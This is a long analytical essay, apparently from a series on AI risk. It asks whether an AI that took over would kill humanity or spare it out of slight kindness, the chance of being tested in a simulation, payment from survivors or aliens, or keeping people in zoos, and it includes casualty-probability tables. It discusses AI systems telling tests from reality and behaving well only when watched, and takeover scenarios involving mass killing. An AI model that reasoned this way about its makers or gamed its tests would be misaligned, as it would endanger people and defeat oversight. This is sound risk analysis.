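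A second reader gave an example to show how slight concern for people could protect them, but it shows how easily such concern can fail. Suppose an AI system counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it uses as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad, by its standards, as losing eight million stars. It would give up the whole solar system to avoid that. But if sparing people delayed it enough to lose a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it would kill everyone.

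Greenblatt replied that he meant caring enough to give up a small share of whatever one has, which he thought was fairly natural. He argued that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critic thought this reluctance was a human quirk about large numbers, and that an advanced AI system was unlikely to share it because it would make the system worse at many other things. Greenblatt didn't find it obvious that advanced minds would care only about how much matter they ended up arranging to their liking.

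The critic is right that having to give up little isn't enough by itself to make a replicator spare its makers. "A billionth of the universe" sounds negligible to us because we think in proportions, but a system that values every galaxy equally would count it as the loss of a whole galaxy. Still, an AI system trained largely on human writing might well learn to think in proportions too, or acquire something like a rule against killing that applies however much it would gain by breaking it. Neither side has direct evidence about this.

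### What a slight motive cannot prevent

A slight preference for sparing people protects them only when killing them would bring almost no benefit. The benefit could be large at times, most obviously during the takeover itself, when a weak AI system may still have reason to fear its makers. If killing people raises its chance of victory by even one percentage point, a willingness to give up a billionth of its resources to spare them won't stop it. This is why Greenblatt expected weaker AI systems to kill more people than stronger ones. Failed takeover attempts could also kill a great many people.

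He took some comfort from human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of the population. His critics answered that the leaders of a coup want people left to rule over, and that a massacre may bring sanctions, whereas an AI system with its own robots needs neither subjects nor trade. But before an AI has won, mass deaths would provoke a stronger response and might drive away human allies it still needs, so it might do better to gather power quietly.

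An impatient AI system would give up much more by sparing its makers. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08% of the value of its future, roughly 50 million times as much as the one part in 60 billion that it would lose to receding galaxies. It would need to care about people quite a lot, rather than just a tiny bit, to accept that loss. But an impatient system would also have less reason to spend years plotting a takeover, and more reason to accept a deal from its makers in the meantime.

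The system might also care slightly about its makers but never act on it. People and organisations are generally bad at looking after very small priorities unrelated to their main work, because even a task that needs few resources takes some attention. Greenblatt thought an AI system running a huge industrial expansion might do better, but he wasn't certain. He also acknowledged that AI systems might race each other so hard that none could slow down for people.

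Finally, an AI system might want to harm people rather than be indifferent to them. Someone asked Christiano why a system with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. He replied that there is less reason for spite to develop, because it does little to help a system during training. The objector suggested that spite could still come from training systems against each other, or from a botched attempt to give them a sense of justice. If a slight motive to spare people can save them because a system gains so little by harming them, a slight motive to harm them could also matter, because an otherwise indifferent system gains nothing by sparing them.

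### Adding up Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared about people or because someone else would give them something in return. He gave a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough to protect people from the industrial expansion. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives 0.68, which he rounded to a 70% chance that the motive would exist and be enough.

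He also gave a 30% chance that the AI systems would care enough about people to devote over a thousandth of their resources to them, so he lowered the 20% to 15%. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which reduced the risk a little more. He ended up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. On average, he expected it to kill about 30% of people.

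He added to this an 8% chance that the AI systems would actively want something that killed a great many people, with extinction in half of those cases. If the industrial expansion hadn't already caused extinction, he guessed that the struggle for power would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Overall, he estimated that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about 50% of people on average. The second figure is an average over very different futures, so it doesn't mean that he expected half of humanity to die.

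We can check these totals by treating the three dangers as independent and multiplying their survival rates. The expansion leaves 70% of people alive, and the struggle for power leaves 75%. The active motives leave 94% if they kill about 6% on average, which is a reasonable reading of Greenblatt's figures. Then 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.94 is about 0.49, so about 51% die. The same method gives a 22% chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's rounded 25%. The table shows the effect of changing one of his figures at a time. We keep his assumption that AI systems with no motive to keep people alive kill everyone.

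| Change | People killed, on average | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 22% |
| A slight motive fails twice as often | 56% | 22% |
| Active motives to harm people are twice as likely | 54% | 26% |
| The struggle for power is twice as deadly | 67% | 27% |
| Chance of a slight motive: 70% | 59% | 36% |
| Chance of a slight motive: 50% | 71% | 54% |
| Chance of a slight motive: 35% | 80% | 68% |
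| Chance of a slight motive: 12.5% | 93% | 89% |

Doubling the deadliness of the struggle raises the average death toll more than raising the chance of no motive from 15% to 30% does. But people disagree far more about the motive, and it has the largest effect on the chance of extinction. The bottom row reflects a view someone holds. One reader of Greenblatt's notes, who accepted the general shape of his argument, couldn't put the chance of even slight caring above 10–15%. That reader thought developers good enough to make an AI system care about people properly would probably have prevented the takeover too.

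The 35% row is close to Greenblatt's own view. In later discussion he gave about a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough about people for their own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on them. Most of his optimism therefore depended on the chance that somebody else would compensate the AI systems for sparing people. Without that chance, and with his other figures unchanged, the argument that sparing people takes few resources would leave extinction more likely than not. By then he had also become a little more pessimistic, and put the chance of something like extinction from industrial expansion alone at perhaps 25%.

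These calculations don't establish how likely extinction is, but they show that someone can agree with Greenblatt that sparing people would take almost no resources, use his method, and still reach an answer close to Soares's. The resources needed would have to increase greatly to change the result, while even a modest change in the probability that anyone is willing to spend them changes it a lot.

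### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

In a reply to Greenblatt published in 2026, the researcher John Clark Levin expected a much more extreme outcome, with either few deaths or almost total extermination. He thought people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back rather than wait quietly for places in a shelter, and would either beat the AI system early or give it a reason to exterminate them. A system would need just the right amount of concern to take people alive but not mind killing billions by accident.

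Levin also argued that societies tend to hold together under attack until their defences fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Hospitals limit deaths in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Once power grids, factories and armies had all failed, people would have little protection against engineered diseases or self-copying robots. He compared this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but gentle enough to spare the rest.

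His point about resistance is a good one, since Greenblatt's shelters would need some cooperation from the people going into them. The point has less force if the AI system already has overwhelming power, because the system could round people up without being threatened. The airliner comparison is weaker because passengers all hit the ground together, while eight billion people live in different places and under different conditions. A disease or a famine can easily kill a third of a population, as the Black Death did.

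Levin also doubted that a rogue AI system would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies. When present systems defy people, he wrote, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona. A system in that state might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal as a result. This is a problem for any argument that an AI system would spare people because it would lose little by doing so, since that matters only if the system weighs its gains and losses. The argument that an indifferent AI system would take every last resource has the same problem, because it assumes just as much careful calculation.

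Levin gave a 29% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone or leave only a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. He wrote that this works out at about 89% of people dead on average if superintelligence takes over, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

That comparison probably exaggerates how much they disagree. The first two groups make up 37% of Levin's cases. If half of people die on average in the 8% group, then the average share who die across both groups is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. So he seems to have counted as takeovers only cases in which more than 1% of people die. Greenblatt's definition also includes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 29 of Levin's remaining 63 percentage points were takeovers of that kind, his figures would give (29 + 4) / 66, or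 50%, the same as Greenblatt's.

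## The case that it would spare its makers because it might be tested or paid

Greenblatt was relying mainly on a third party to compensate AI systems for sparing people. Compensation could persuade even a replicator that cared nothing about its makers, as long as it wanted something the third party could supply. The makers themselves would have little left to offer after a takeover. The third party might be a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI and was running the replicator's entire world as a test, or aliens the replicator met in space.

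### Dr. Evil and his double

In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga published a puzzle about a villain called Dr. Evil, who learns that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of him in identical surroundings. The duplicate will be tortured unless it surrenders, and Dr. Evil cannot tell whether he is the original. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil would surrender. Nelson (2007) noted in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, a post on his blog about what future AI systems might believe, that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion.

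Rolf Nelson had already proposed something similar for an AI. On a mailing list in 2007, he imagined a rogue AI that was about to turn the Earth into computers because its only goal was to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. He promised that if humanity built a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to recreate the rogue one in a simulation, with the same beliefs and observations. He would let the copy finish its calculation if it reformed, but would switch it off before it finished if it tried to destroy mankind. A real rogue AI that had read this promise on the internet could not be sure it wasn't the copy.

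A simulation here is a computer model of a world, detailed enough for a mind inside it to perceive things and act. Bostrom (2003) argued that future civilisations might run vast numbers of simulated human minds, and that we might be among them. He assumed that a mind could run on a computer as well as in a brain, which is easy to grant for an AI, since it is already software. He also used a principle of indifference. If nine in ten minds with exactly your evidence are in simulations, and nothing tells you which kind you are, you should be 90% confident that you are in one.

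Nelson's promise therefore works only if the AI can't distinguish the simulation from reality when it makes its choice. If it could, it would behave well in the simulation and kill its makers in the real world. Some carmakers similarly sold engines with software that detected emissions tests and made the engines run cleanly only during them.

Bostrom later named the idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) describes how an AI that believes it might be in a simulation, and whose goals are easily satisfied, may behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward. The belief changes the AI's idea of how to achieve its goals, but not the goals themselves. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) compares this belief to an off-switch that the AI can't stop anyone from pressing.

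Modest goals make an AI much easier to influence. Suppose sparing people would lower the calculating AI's chance of finishing from 100% to 99.9% in the real world, while killing them would lower it to zero in a simulation. Sparing them is the better choice if the AI sees even a one in a thousand chance that it is in the simulation. An AI that wants as many planets as possible gives up something it values whenever it leaves one alone, so it would need a better offer.

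### Matolcsi's offer

David Matolcsi (2024) set out such an offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. It assumes that some civilisations like ours will build a superintelligence that shares their values, and will go on to settle a large part of the universe. These survivors would then do the following:

1. They simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world.
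2. When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the survivors watch how it treats its makers.
3. To pass the test, the AI must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes much more intelligent or starts investigating whether its world is real.
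4. If the AI passes, the survivors reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, which it may use for almost anything except torture.
5. If it fails, they stop it. The most it can expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over a real world faces the same choice with the same evidence. If it rewrites its code so that it must spare its makers, it can still conquer everything beyond the Earth. As its empire grows, it will become more confident that nobody would simulate so much space, but by then the promise will be part of its code. The AI would have to reliably bind itself and all its successors, which is a version of the problem its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi expects it to work on that problem anyway, because it wouldn't want its successors to escape its control.

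Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed during its takeover, but would still give it two planets if it permanently left some people alive and free. He would add ten more if it improved the Earth in ways the inhabitants didn't object to. Soares doubts that people could specify what they want precisely enough for any such bargain. Matolcsi replies that he is mostly asking the AI to leave people alone, and that training already teaches these systems to predict what humans will reward.

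### When sparing pays

Let p be the probability that the AI is in a test, R the number of planets it gets for passing, and c the number it gives up by sparing its makers in the real world. Compared with killing them, sparing them gains R planets if the world is a test and loses c if it is real. On average, sparing them is better when

p · R > (1 − p) · c

or, rearranged, when

p > c / (R + c)

With a reward of ten planets and a loss of one, p has to be greater than 1/11, or about 9%. At p = 1/2, the AI would expect to gain five planets and lose half of one.

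The formula assumes that the AI values every real planet equally, places no value on simulated ones, and gets nothing worth having if it fails. It also assumes that the AI trusts the survivors to pay, and that every world is either one of their tests or real.

An AI that kept the Earth habitable could lose far more than one planet. Doing so might delay its expansion by a month, which Christiano estimates would put about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe beyond its reach. That is about 17 billion stars if there are ten billion reachable galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, so an offer of ten planets would be far too small. Matolcsi anticipated this and proposed offering well over whatever the AI expected to lose. He put the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million, even if aliens were expanding towards us, and thought people could easily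 set aside one part in ten million for this.

Whether survivors can afford this depends on how common they are. Suppose that a share w of civilisations like ours survive and that AI systems take over the rest. Each surviving civilisation runs N tests. Then p = wN / (wN + 1 − w), and the condition for sparing becomes

w · N · R > (1 − w) · c

N · R is the total that each surviving civilisation gives out in rewards if every AI passes. Running more tests on the same budget makes no difference, because the AI becomes more confident that it is in a test but the reward shrinks to match. The table shows the smallest share of civilisations that would have to survive, if each survivor controls about as much of the universe as a victorious AI would.

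| Each survivor's total payment | Sparing loses one part in 60 billion | Sparing loses one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| One part in 10 million | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 11 |
| One part in a million | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 100 |
| One part in a thousand | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Everything | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 100 million |

At least one civilisation in eleven would have to survive for Matolcsi's suggested budget to cover his highest estimate of the loss. Someone who gave humanity a 5% chance of survival would have to hope that survivors would spend more than he suggests, though not an impossible amount.

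### Whether survivors could and would pay

Soares had attacked earlier versions of this idea in his essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. In one version, people ask the AI for half the universe and promise to spend 1% of the universe on its goals in return. Accepting would leave the AI with 51% of the universe, when it could refuse and keep all of it. Matolcsi avoids this problem because his survivors compensate the AI from a universe they already control. But Soares also objected to compensation from survivors, and he and Matolcsi debated his objections at length.

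One objection was that survivors might be far too rare. Soares was thinking of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps splitting into branches where different things happen. Giving humanity a 20% chance of survival doesn't mean believing that it survives in 20% of branches. An engineer may be unsure whether a bridge will hold, but if the design is bad, the bridge will collapse in nearly all branches. If survival required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, only about one branch in 4×10²² (2⁷⁵) would contain survivors. They would have to pay nearly 40 times as many stars as their universe contains to compensate AI systems for one star in each of the other branches.

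Soares later explained that he had chosen 75 as roughly the point where survivors couldn't buy even one star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. If sparing people delays the AI by a month, survivors become unable to compensate it much sooner, at about 36 coincidences.

Matolcsi replied that the payers needn't come from branches that split off recently. A branch that split off 200 years ago would contain different people, who might have handled AI better and made the same offer. Soares answered that such distant survivors would have a huge number of lost civilisations to pay for. But there would also be a huge number of survivors, and the formula shows Matolcsi was right that only the ratio of survivors to lost civilisations matters.

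He also thought Soares's pessimism about recent branches was hard to reconcile with his work on AI safety. If a year of chance events, such as a researcher falling ill for a month, barely changes humanity's prospects, he argued, then a year of research can't change them much either, and Soares might do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares replied that he didn't know which outcome the laws of physics had made nearly certain, and that people should still try to do well in a universe where everything is determined. That is a good reason to keep working, but the number of survivors is still unknown. A superintelligence might estimate it much better than either of them could, and its estimate could be low.

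Another objection was that survivors wouldn't know whom to pay, since one lost civilisation's AI might want paperclips and another's might want giant gold obelisks. In Matolcsi's scheme, survivors watch a particular AI develop in the simulation and pay that one in whatever it wants. Soares then argued that they would mostly simulate AI systems that had never existed anywhere, but he withdrew this objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi. Survivors could, for instance, look for real alien species in their own region that were about to build a dangerous AI. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was one of the chosen cases would still have reason to accept the deal.

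Some AI systems might want things that no decent civilisation would provide. Matolcsi suggested looking for substitutes, such as robot foxes for an AI that loved fox-hunting, but he accepted that there might be no tolerable deal with some AIs.

The survivors might also prefer to keep their planets. Soares guessed that one big flourishing universe would be worth more than two half-sized ones, so paying for a rescue elsewhere would be a poor use of resources. Matolcsi pointed out that not everybody has to agree, since people who remember being afraid for their children could pay from their own share. Other readers doubted that anyone alive today can bind their distant future self, just as an adult will ignore a childhood promise to spend every penny on comics. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on comics. This seems plausible,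 and if half the surviving civilisations broke the promise, the other half could make up for it by paying twice as much.

Soares's last objection was that a superintelligence would recognise the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it. An AI could check for that power by solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. This argument is strong against tests that people could run today, but weaker against a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies, which could alter the AI's senses or even its thoughts. As a last resort, Matolcsi would use real planets under a fake sky. The AI also has to decide while it is still young, because a long investigation counts as failing the test.

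However, the survivors' ethics could help an AI tell whether it is being tested. Matolcsi wouldn't create any being that would always regret its existence, even if it passed the test. An AI whose life was constant misery might therefore infer that no kind civilisation had made its world as a test. It could then kill its makers without worrying about losing the reward.

### The same bargain without a simulation

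The offer can also be an *acausal trade*, a bargain between parties who can't communicate. The survivors predict what AI systems do in worlds where people lost, and give planets in their own world to those that would spare their makers. An AI in one of those other worlds predicts this and spares its makers. Each party makes a small sacrifice in its own world and gets something it wants in the other. The survivors may still have to simulate the AI to predict it accurately.

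Whether an AI would accept depends partly on how it makes decisions. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. An AI that reasoned this way would spare its makers if it thought it might be in a test, because its mercy would then cause the reward. Once it was sure its world was real, it would see no benefit in mercy, because nothing it did could affect the survivors.

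An agent using *updateless decision theory* follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. Such an AI could spare its makers even with proof that its world was real, because AIs with that plan get more planets across all worlds combined. It would also need to care about planets it can never reach. One reader of Matolcsi's proposal said they cared only about the real world and saw no reason to act otherwise.

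Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the action it would be most glad to learn it had taken. An AI that used this theory might treat sparing its makers as evidence that the survivors had predicted this and rewarded it. But Nelson worried that such an AI might instead create many simulated copies of itself. If it rewarded the copies that ignored their makers' wishes, it could become confident that it was one of them.

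Several readers thought the simulations were a distraction, since an AI that weighs costs and benefits perfectly would care only about the total reward. Matolcsi agreed, but doubted that the first AI to take over would reason so precisely. A million tests that offer ten planets each might persuade an AI that would ignore a single test offering ten million, though the total is the same.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows formally how doubt about being in a simulation can lead to cooperation. Two AI agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Before choosing, they watch a simulation of themselves playing the game. Each simulation contains another, because simulated agents with nothing to watch would know they weren't real. Each attempt to start a simulation has a 1% chance of failing, so an average of 99 are nested before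 the last pair has to act without watching one. An agent that defects may be simulated, and if agents copy what they see, its choice may lead the real pair to defect. Each agent therefore has a reason to cooperate. But both agents know about the simulations and depend on each other's choices. A replicator that has already defeated its makers doesn't need their cooperation, so the survivors would have to give it a reason to spare them.

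### Threats and rival simulators

An AI that gives in to threats gives others a reason to threaten it, so Soares expects a well-designed one to ignore them, even when giving in would leave it better off in a particular case. It might rewrite itself to disregard threats before looking at the outside world. Matolcsi also rejects threats on moral grounds, so he proposes giving the AI planets if it spares its makers, but not punishing it if it doesn't.

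Whether the test is a threat or an offer depends on what the AI wants. If it wants real planets, it loses nothing by failing a test, because without the test it would have had no planets in the survivors' universe. If it wants as many of its copies as possible to live happily, it might see the survivors as making copies of it just to disappoint them. Matolcsi would bargain harder with an AI that wanted only to survive. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it merely left people alone, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them needlessly. Even AIs that did needless harm would get some chance of a life they wouldn't otherwise have had, but an AI could easily take these terms as a threat.

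The survivors may also have competitors who run tests that reward killing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a hostile superintelligence that runs many simulations of a predictive AI to influence what the real one predicts. A victorious replicator could similarly simulate its own early history and reward copies that killed their makers. Suppose an AI sees a 30% chance that it is in a test that rewards mercy with ten planets, a 20% chance that it is in one that rewards killing with ten planets, and a 50% chance that its world is real, where mercy means giving up one planet. On average, mercy gains three planets and gives up 2.5, so the AI spares its makers. If the hostile test is also 30% likely, leaving a 40% chance that the world is real, mercy gives up 3.4 planets to gain three, so the AI kills them.

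Matolcsi thinks friendly simulators would usually outbid hostile ones. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that simply wants more planets wouldn't give up more than it expected to gain. This is a good reason to expect planet-maximisers to be outbid, but a simulator might have other reasons to reward cruelty, or might reward something unrelated to the makers. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people who think they may be in a simulation should live more for today, be more entertaining and care less about others. *A testable framework for AI alignment* therefore proposes teaching AI systems to believe that their simulators run the world for the development of humanity. An AI that learned this without good evidence might later reason its way out of it.

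### Replicators that no offer can reach

The prospect of being tested or rewarded could not influence grey goo or a mirror bacterium. A mindless replicator has no beliefs about whether its world is real, makes no predictions about who might reward it, and wants nothing that anyone could give it. Even if survivors simulated many Earths being eaten by nanomachines, the real nanomachines would behave the same way.

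Some replicators with goals would not be swayed either. Nelson listed ways an AI could be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a simulation. Its developers might have built in the assumption that its world is real, or evolution among AI systems might have favoured those that acted as though it were. It might also aim never to let anyone manipulate it, even with rewards. Nelson thought his plan would need a lot of luck but was worth trying because so much was at stake. Matolcsi is more confident, though he admits that an AI might be like some people who are very shrewd in politics but would still laugh at an argument about invisible simulators.

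Like slight kindness, the offer would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing people might improve the AI's chances. Matolcsi says the AI might use weapons of mass destruction if they were the surest way to win.

### Selling the makers to aliens

An AI that expanded through space might meet aliens who valued living humans and would pay for them. This would be ordinary trade, so the AI wouldn't have to doubt that its world was real or care about planets it could never reach. It would only have to think such buyers likely enough to justify keeping something to sell. If humans survive only because someone pays for them, Soares finds it more believable that the buyers would be aliens than survivors in other worlds.

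He also argued that Matolcsi's scheme reduces to a sale of this kind. Suppose a civilisation hides from an AI and gives it two stars in return for leaving one to its makers. The civilisation could instead reveal itself, buy the makers for one star and give them another. Either way, the AI gains one star and the makers get one, but in the sale the civilisation doesn't have to fake the sky the AI sees.

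Buyers may be a long way off, however. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since aliens much more common than that would already have reached the Earth. If they and the AI expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. Rather than leave people free on Earth for all that time, the AI could scan their brains, kill them and store the scans, which would take up much less room and couldn't build a rival. Aliens who cared about bodily survival might pay more for living people, but the AI would have to guess that long before it met them.

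Aliens might also agree in advance to pool resources, as in an insurance fund, to rescue one another from runaway AI. One reader guessed that evolved species, rather than runaway AI systems, control about half of the universe's resources, and that even a thousandth would be enough to pay for most rescues. Soares expected such a fund to need large contributions, because if building a safe AI is hard for one species, it is probably hard for the others, so most members would make claims. He also thought kind aliens might find it easier to recreate lost people in their own territory than to pay the AI that had killed them.

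Not every buyer would be kind, since some aliens might want humans as curiosities or want to alter them to suit their own tastes. Soares therefore expects any future that people got this way to be strange rather than pleasant.

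## The case that it would keep its makers in a reserve, a zoo or a simulation

A replicator that kept only its makers' brain scans, in case a buyer turned up, would not have spared them. It might instead keep them alive on its own terms. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said that if computers took control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes the remark to argue that being kept as pets would be a disaster.

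### What a keeper could preserve

Containment could preserve nearly everything people have now, or almost nothing:

| Form | What it preserves | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Protected Earth | Living people, their societies and the natural world | Everything beyond the Earth, and any power to change the arrangement |
| Small managed habitat | Some living people and their descendants | The Earth, much of their culture and probably control over births |
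| Uploads in a simulated world | Memories, characters and relationships | Their bodies and any hold on the physical world |
| Stored brain scans | A record of each person | Their lives, unless somebody runs the scans |
| Stored genomes | Instructions for growing new humans | Their lives and everything they ever learned |

Keeping people on a protected Earth is the form of containment closest to sparing them. If the replicator only stopped people from building advanced computers or leaving the planet, daily life could go on much as it did in 1950. People might not even know about the limits, which is roughly what the "zoo hypothesis" proposes about aliens and us.

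A habitat could hold everyone or only a few hundred people. Housing eight billion people with 125 cubic metres of material each would take 1,000 cubic kilometres, about a billionth of the Earth's volume. But a keeper that wanted only to preserve the species would have no reason to house everybody, and would have to limit births if the habitat couldn't grow.

Keeping only human genomes would take up the least room. A genome has about three billion letters, which take about 750 megabytes to store, so an ordinary phone could hold a hundred genomes. A genome contains no language or memories, so someone would have to bring up the first new children. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that humanity will probably survive AI but with hardly any power. In the discussion below the essay, its author describes how a very stingy superintelligence might restart humanity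 from genomes and internet archives, with AI systems pretending to be the society the children were born into. The species would then continue even though everyone alive today would be dead.

One replicator could use several of these methods and still kill its makers. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario about a race to build superintelligence, an AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases because people are in the way of its factories. Its robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival". It also breeds human-like creatures that resemble us about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They sit in imitation offices all day and excitedly approve of whatever the AI does.

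### Why it might keep anyone

A runaway replicator might keep its makers out of curiosity, as Chakrabarti (2025) argues in an open letter to future AI systems. Humans are the only advanced species known to have evolved, so studying them could help an AI understand any others it met. Their way of thinking may also complement its own. A few people in every few billion have ideas that nobody could have predicted, and the rest maintain the civilisation those few depend on.

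Only the last of these points gives the AI a reason to keep billions of people. It could learn most of what it wanted to know about an evolved species from a few thousand people and good records. Its curiosity might also run out, or lead it to experiment on people, as human curiosity about mice has led to experiments that harm them.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of their book's online supplement. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry, which could rearrange humans' atoms into something more symmetrical instead of keeping humans for their matching left and right sides. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies as compactly as possible. They think the same problem defeats the plan of Elon Musk's company xAI, which hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity will want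 people around.

But an AI interested in these particular humans, like one fond of them, would not be satisfied with substitutes. If it wanted to know what would become of the species that built it, it couldn't find out from improved copies.

Insurance is a second motive. Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023), in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, the letter that Chakrabarti updated, point out that a young AI still has a lot to learn and may discover a use for humans later. Suppose it sees a probability p that it will one day want them, and rebuilding them from nothing would take r units of its resources. If keeping them takes c units, and it cares only about using as little as possible on average, it should keep them when

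c < p · r

If p is 1% and r is 1,000 units, it should be willing to use up to 10 units to keep them. But good records make rebuilding easier. If scanning everyone cut r to 50 units, the limit would fall to half a unit, and living people would be less worth keeping. The probability p may also fall. One reader answered the letter in the voice of an AI that wanted only to make squiggles. The reader wrote that it would keep humans while it was unsure, but would eventually work out the best plan for making squiggles, so its uncertainty would not protect them for long.

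The insurance motive is strongest for something that nobody could ever rebuild, and a living society might be like that. But people have let irreplaceable things disappear. The gastric-brooding frog of Queensland swallowed its eggs and raised its tadpoles in its stomach, where it somehow switched off the acid. Researchers hoped to learn from this about stomach ulcers, but the frog vanished from the wild in the early 1980s and died out in captivity soon afterwards.

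The third motive is attachment, which is what Minsky had in mind. Jones (2026), in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, compares our possible future with the life of his two dogs. The dogs have good food, healthcare and time to play, and don't work, but somebody else designs and controls everything around them. Their ancestors were wolves that came to human campfires for warmth and scraps, without being captured, and gave up freedom for security over many generations. Jones asks who is already sitting beside the campfires of AI. Containment could begin in the same way, with people accepting comfort from machines until they could no longer refuse it.

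A keeper that is attached to its animals may also change them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that few people want to preserve nature exactly as it is. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. Many of us would alter the flies so that they caused less pain if we had good enough technology. An AI that liked humans might find some of our states of mind just as unpleasant, and breed people who never felt lonely or who had no music.

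### Killing them or watching them

A replicator could confine its makers instead of killing them, to stop them from building a rival. Soares thinks killing them would be easier, since captives would never stop trying to outwit their watchers. Even a small risk of failure adds up over a long time. If confinement has a one in a million chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails is about 0.1% over a thousand years and 63% over a million.

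The less technology people still had, the easier they would be to monitor. If they had no chip factories, the replicator could look for new ones from orbit instead of following each person. Uploads would be even easier to control, because they couldn't affect the physical world unless they found a flaw in the software that confined them.

Even assigning a monitor to follow each person would take little energy. Eight billion monitors that used 100 watts each would need 8×10¹¹ watts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. For a replicator with the whole output of the Sun, that would be about two parts in a million billion of its power. A lapse in monitoring would also matter less by then, because people would be starting work on their first rival to a replicator that already controlled a solar system or more.

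Soares's claim is therefore most plausible for a replicator that can kill everyone but is still confined to one planet, where a rival might catch up with it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise places most of the remaining extinction risk in the period before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage.

However, a replicator would need a reason to watch people, even though doing so is easy. If it wanted only to be safe from its makers, killing them would make it just as safe. Fear of a rival can explain why it would confine people it already wanted to keep, but it would always need another motive for keeping them, such as curiosity or the hope of finding a buyer.

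### What kept animals alive

Humans have put many other species in this position. Around 1920 the United States had about 25 million farm horses and mules. Tractors, lorries and cars took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. The country now has more than six million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing and showing them, but that is still far fewer than when people needed them for work.

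The last wild European bison died in 1927, when about 50 remained in zoos and private parks. All those alive today descend from 12 animals, and by 2019 more than 6,000 were living free. Conservationists rightly regard this recovery as a triumph, but a replicator that rebuilt humanity from 12 founders would have preserved almost none of the eight billion people now alive.

Small herds also lose genetic variety quickly. In a simple model, a breeding population of N animals loses about 1/(2N) of its variety in each generation. A herd that stayed at twelve would lose about a third in ten generations, while a herd of a thousand would lose only 0.5%. A keeper that wanted a healthy human population for tens of thousands of years would need at least a few thousand people, or a store of genes.

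A captive species' survival can depend on having more than one keeper, as it did for Père David's deer. By the nineteenth century the deer had long been extinct in the wild, and the only herd lived in the Chinese emperor's walled hunting park near Beijing. A flood broke the wall in the 1890s, and hungry people ate many of the deer. Soldiers ate most of the rest in 1900. The species survived because European zoos had already acquired some, and the Duke of Bedford gathered the last 18 on his estate in England. His family sent deer back to China in 1985. If a single replicator controlled everything, no other keeper could save its captives if it failed to keep them alive.

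Looking only at species that people saved makes captivity seem safer than it is. Passenger pigeons once numbered in the billions, but the last known one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Many other species died out without anyone trying to keep them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people campaign for pandas while unappealing creatures such as the giant earwig get hardly any attention.

Other animals do well because they are useful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees. People could probably wipe bees out, but they protect them because crops need pollinating. But being useful doesn't guarantee an animal a good life. Farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens alive at any one time, many in terrible conditions, and have bred some to grow breasts so heavy that the birds can't walk.

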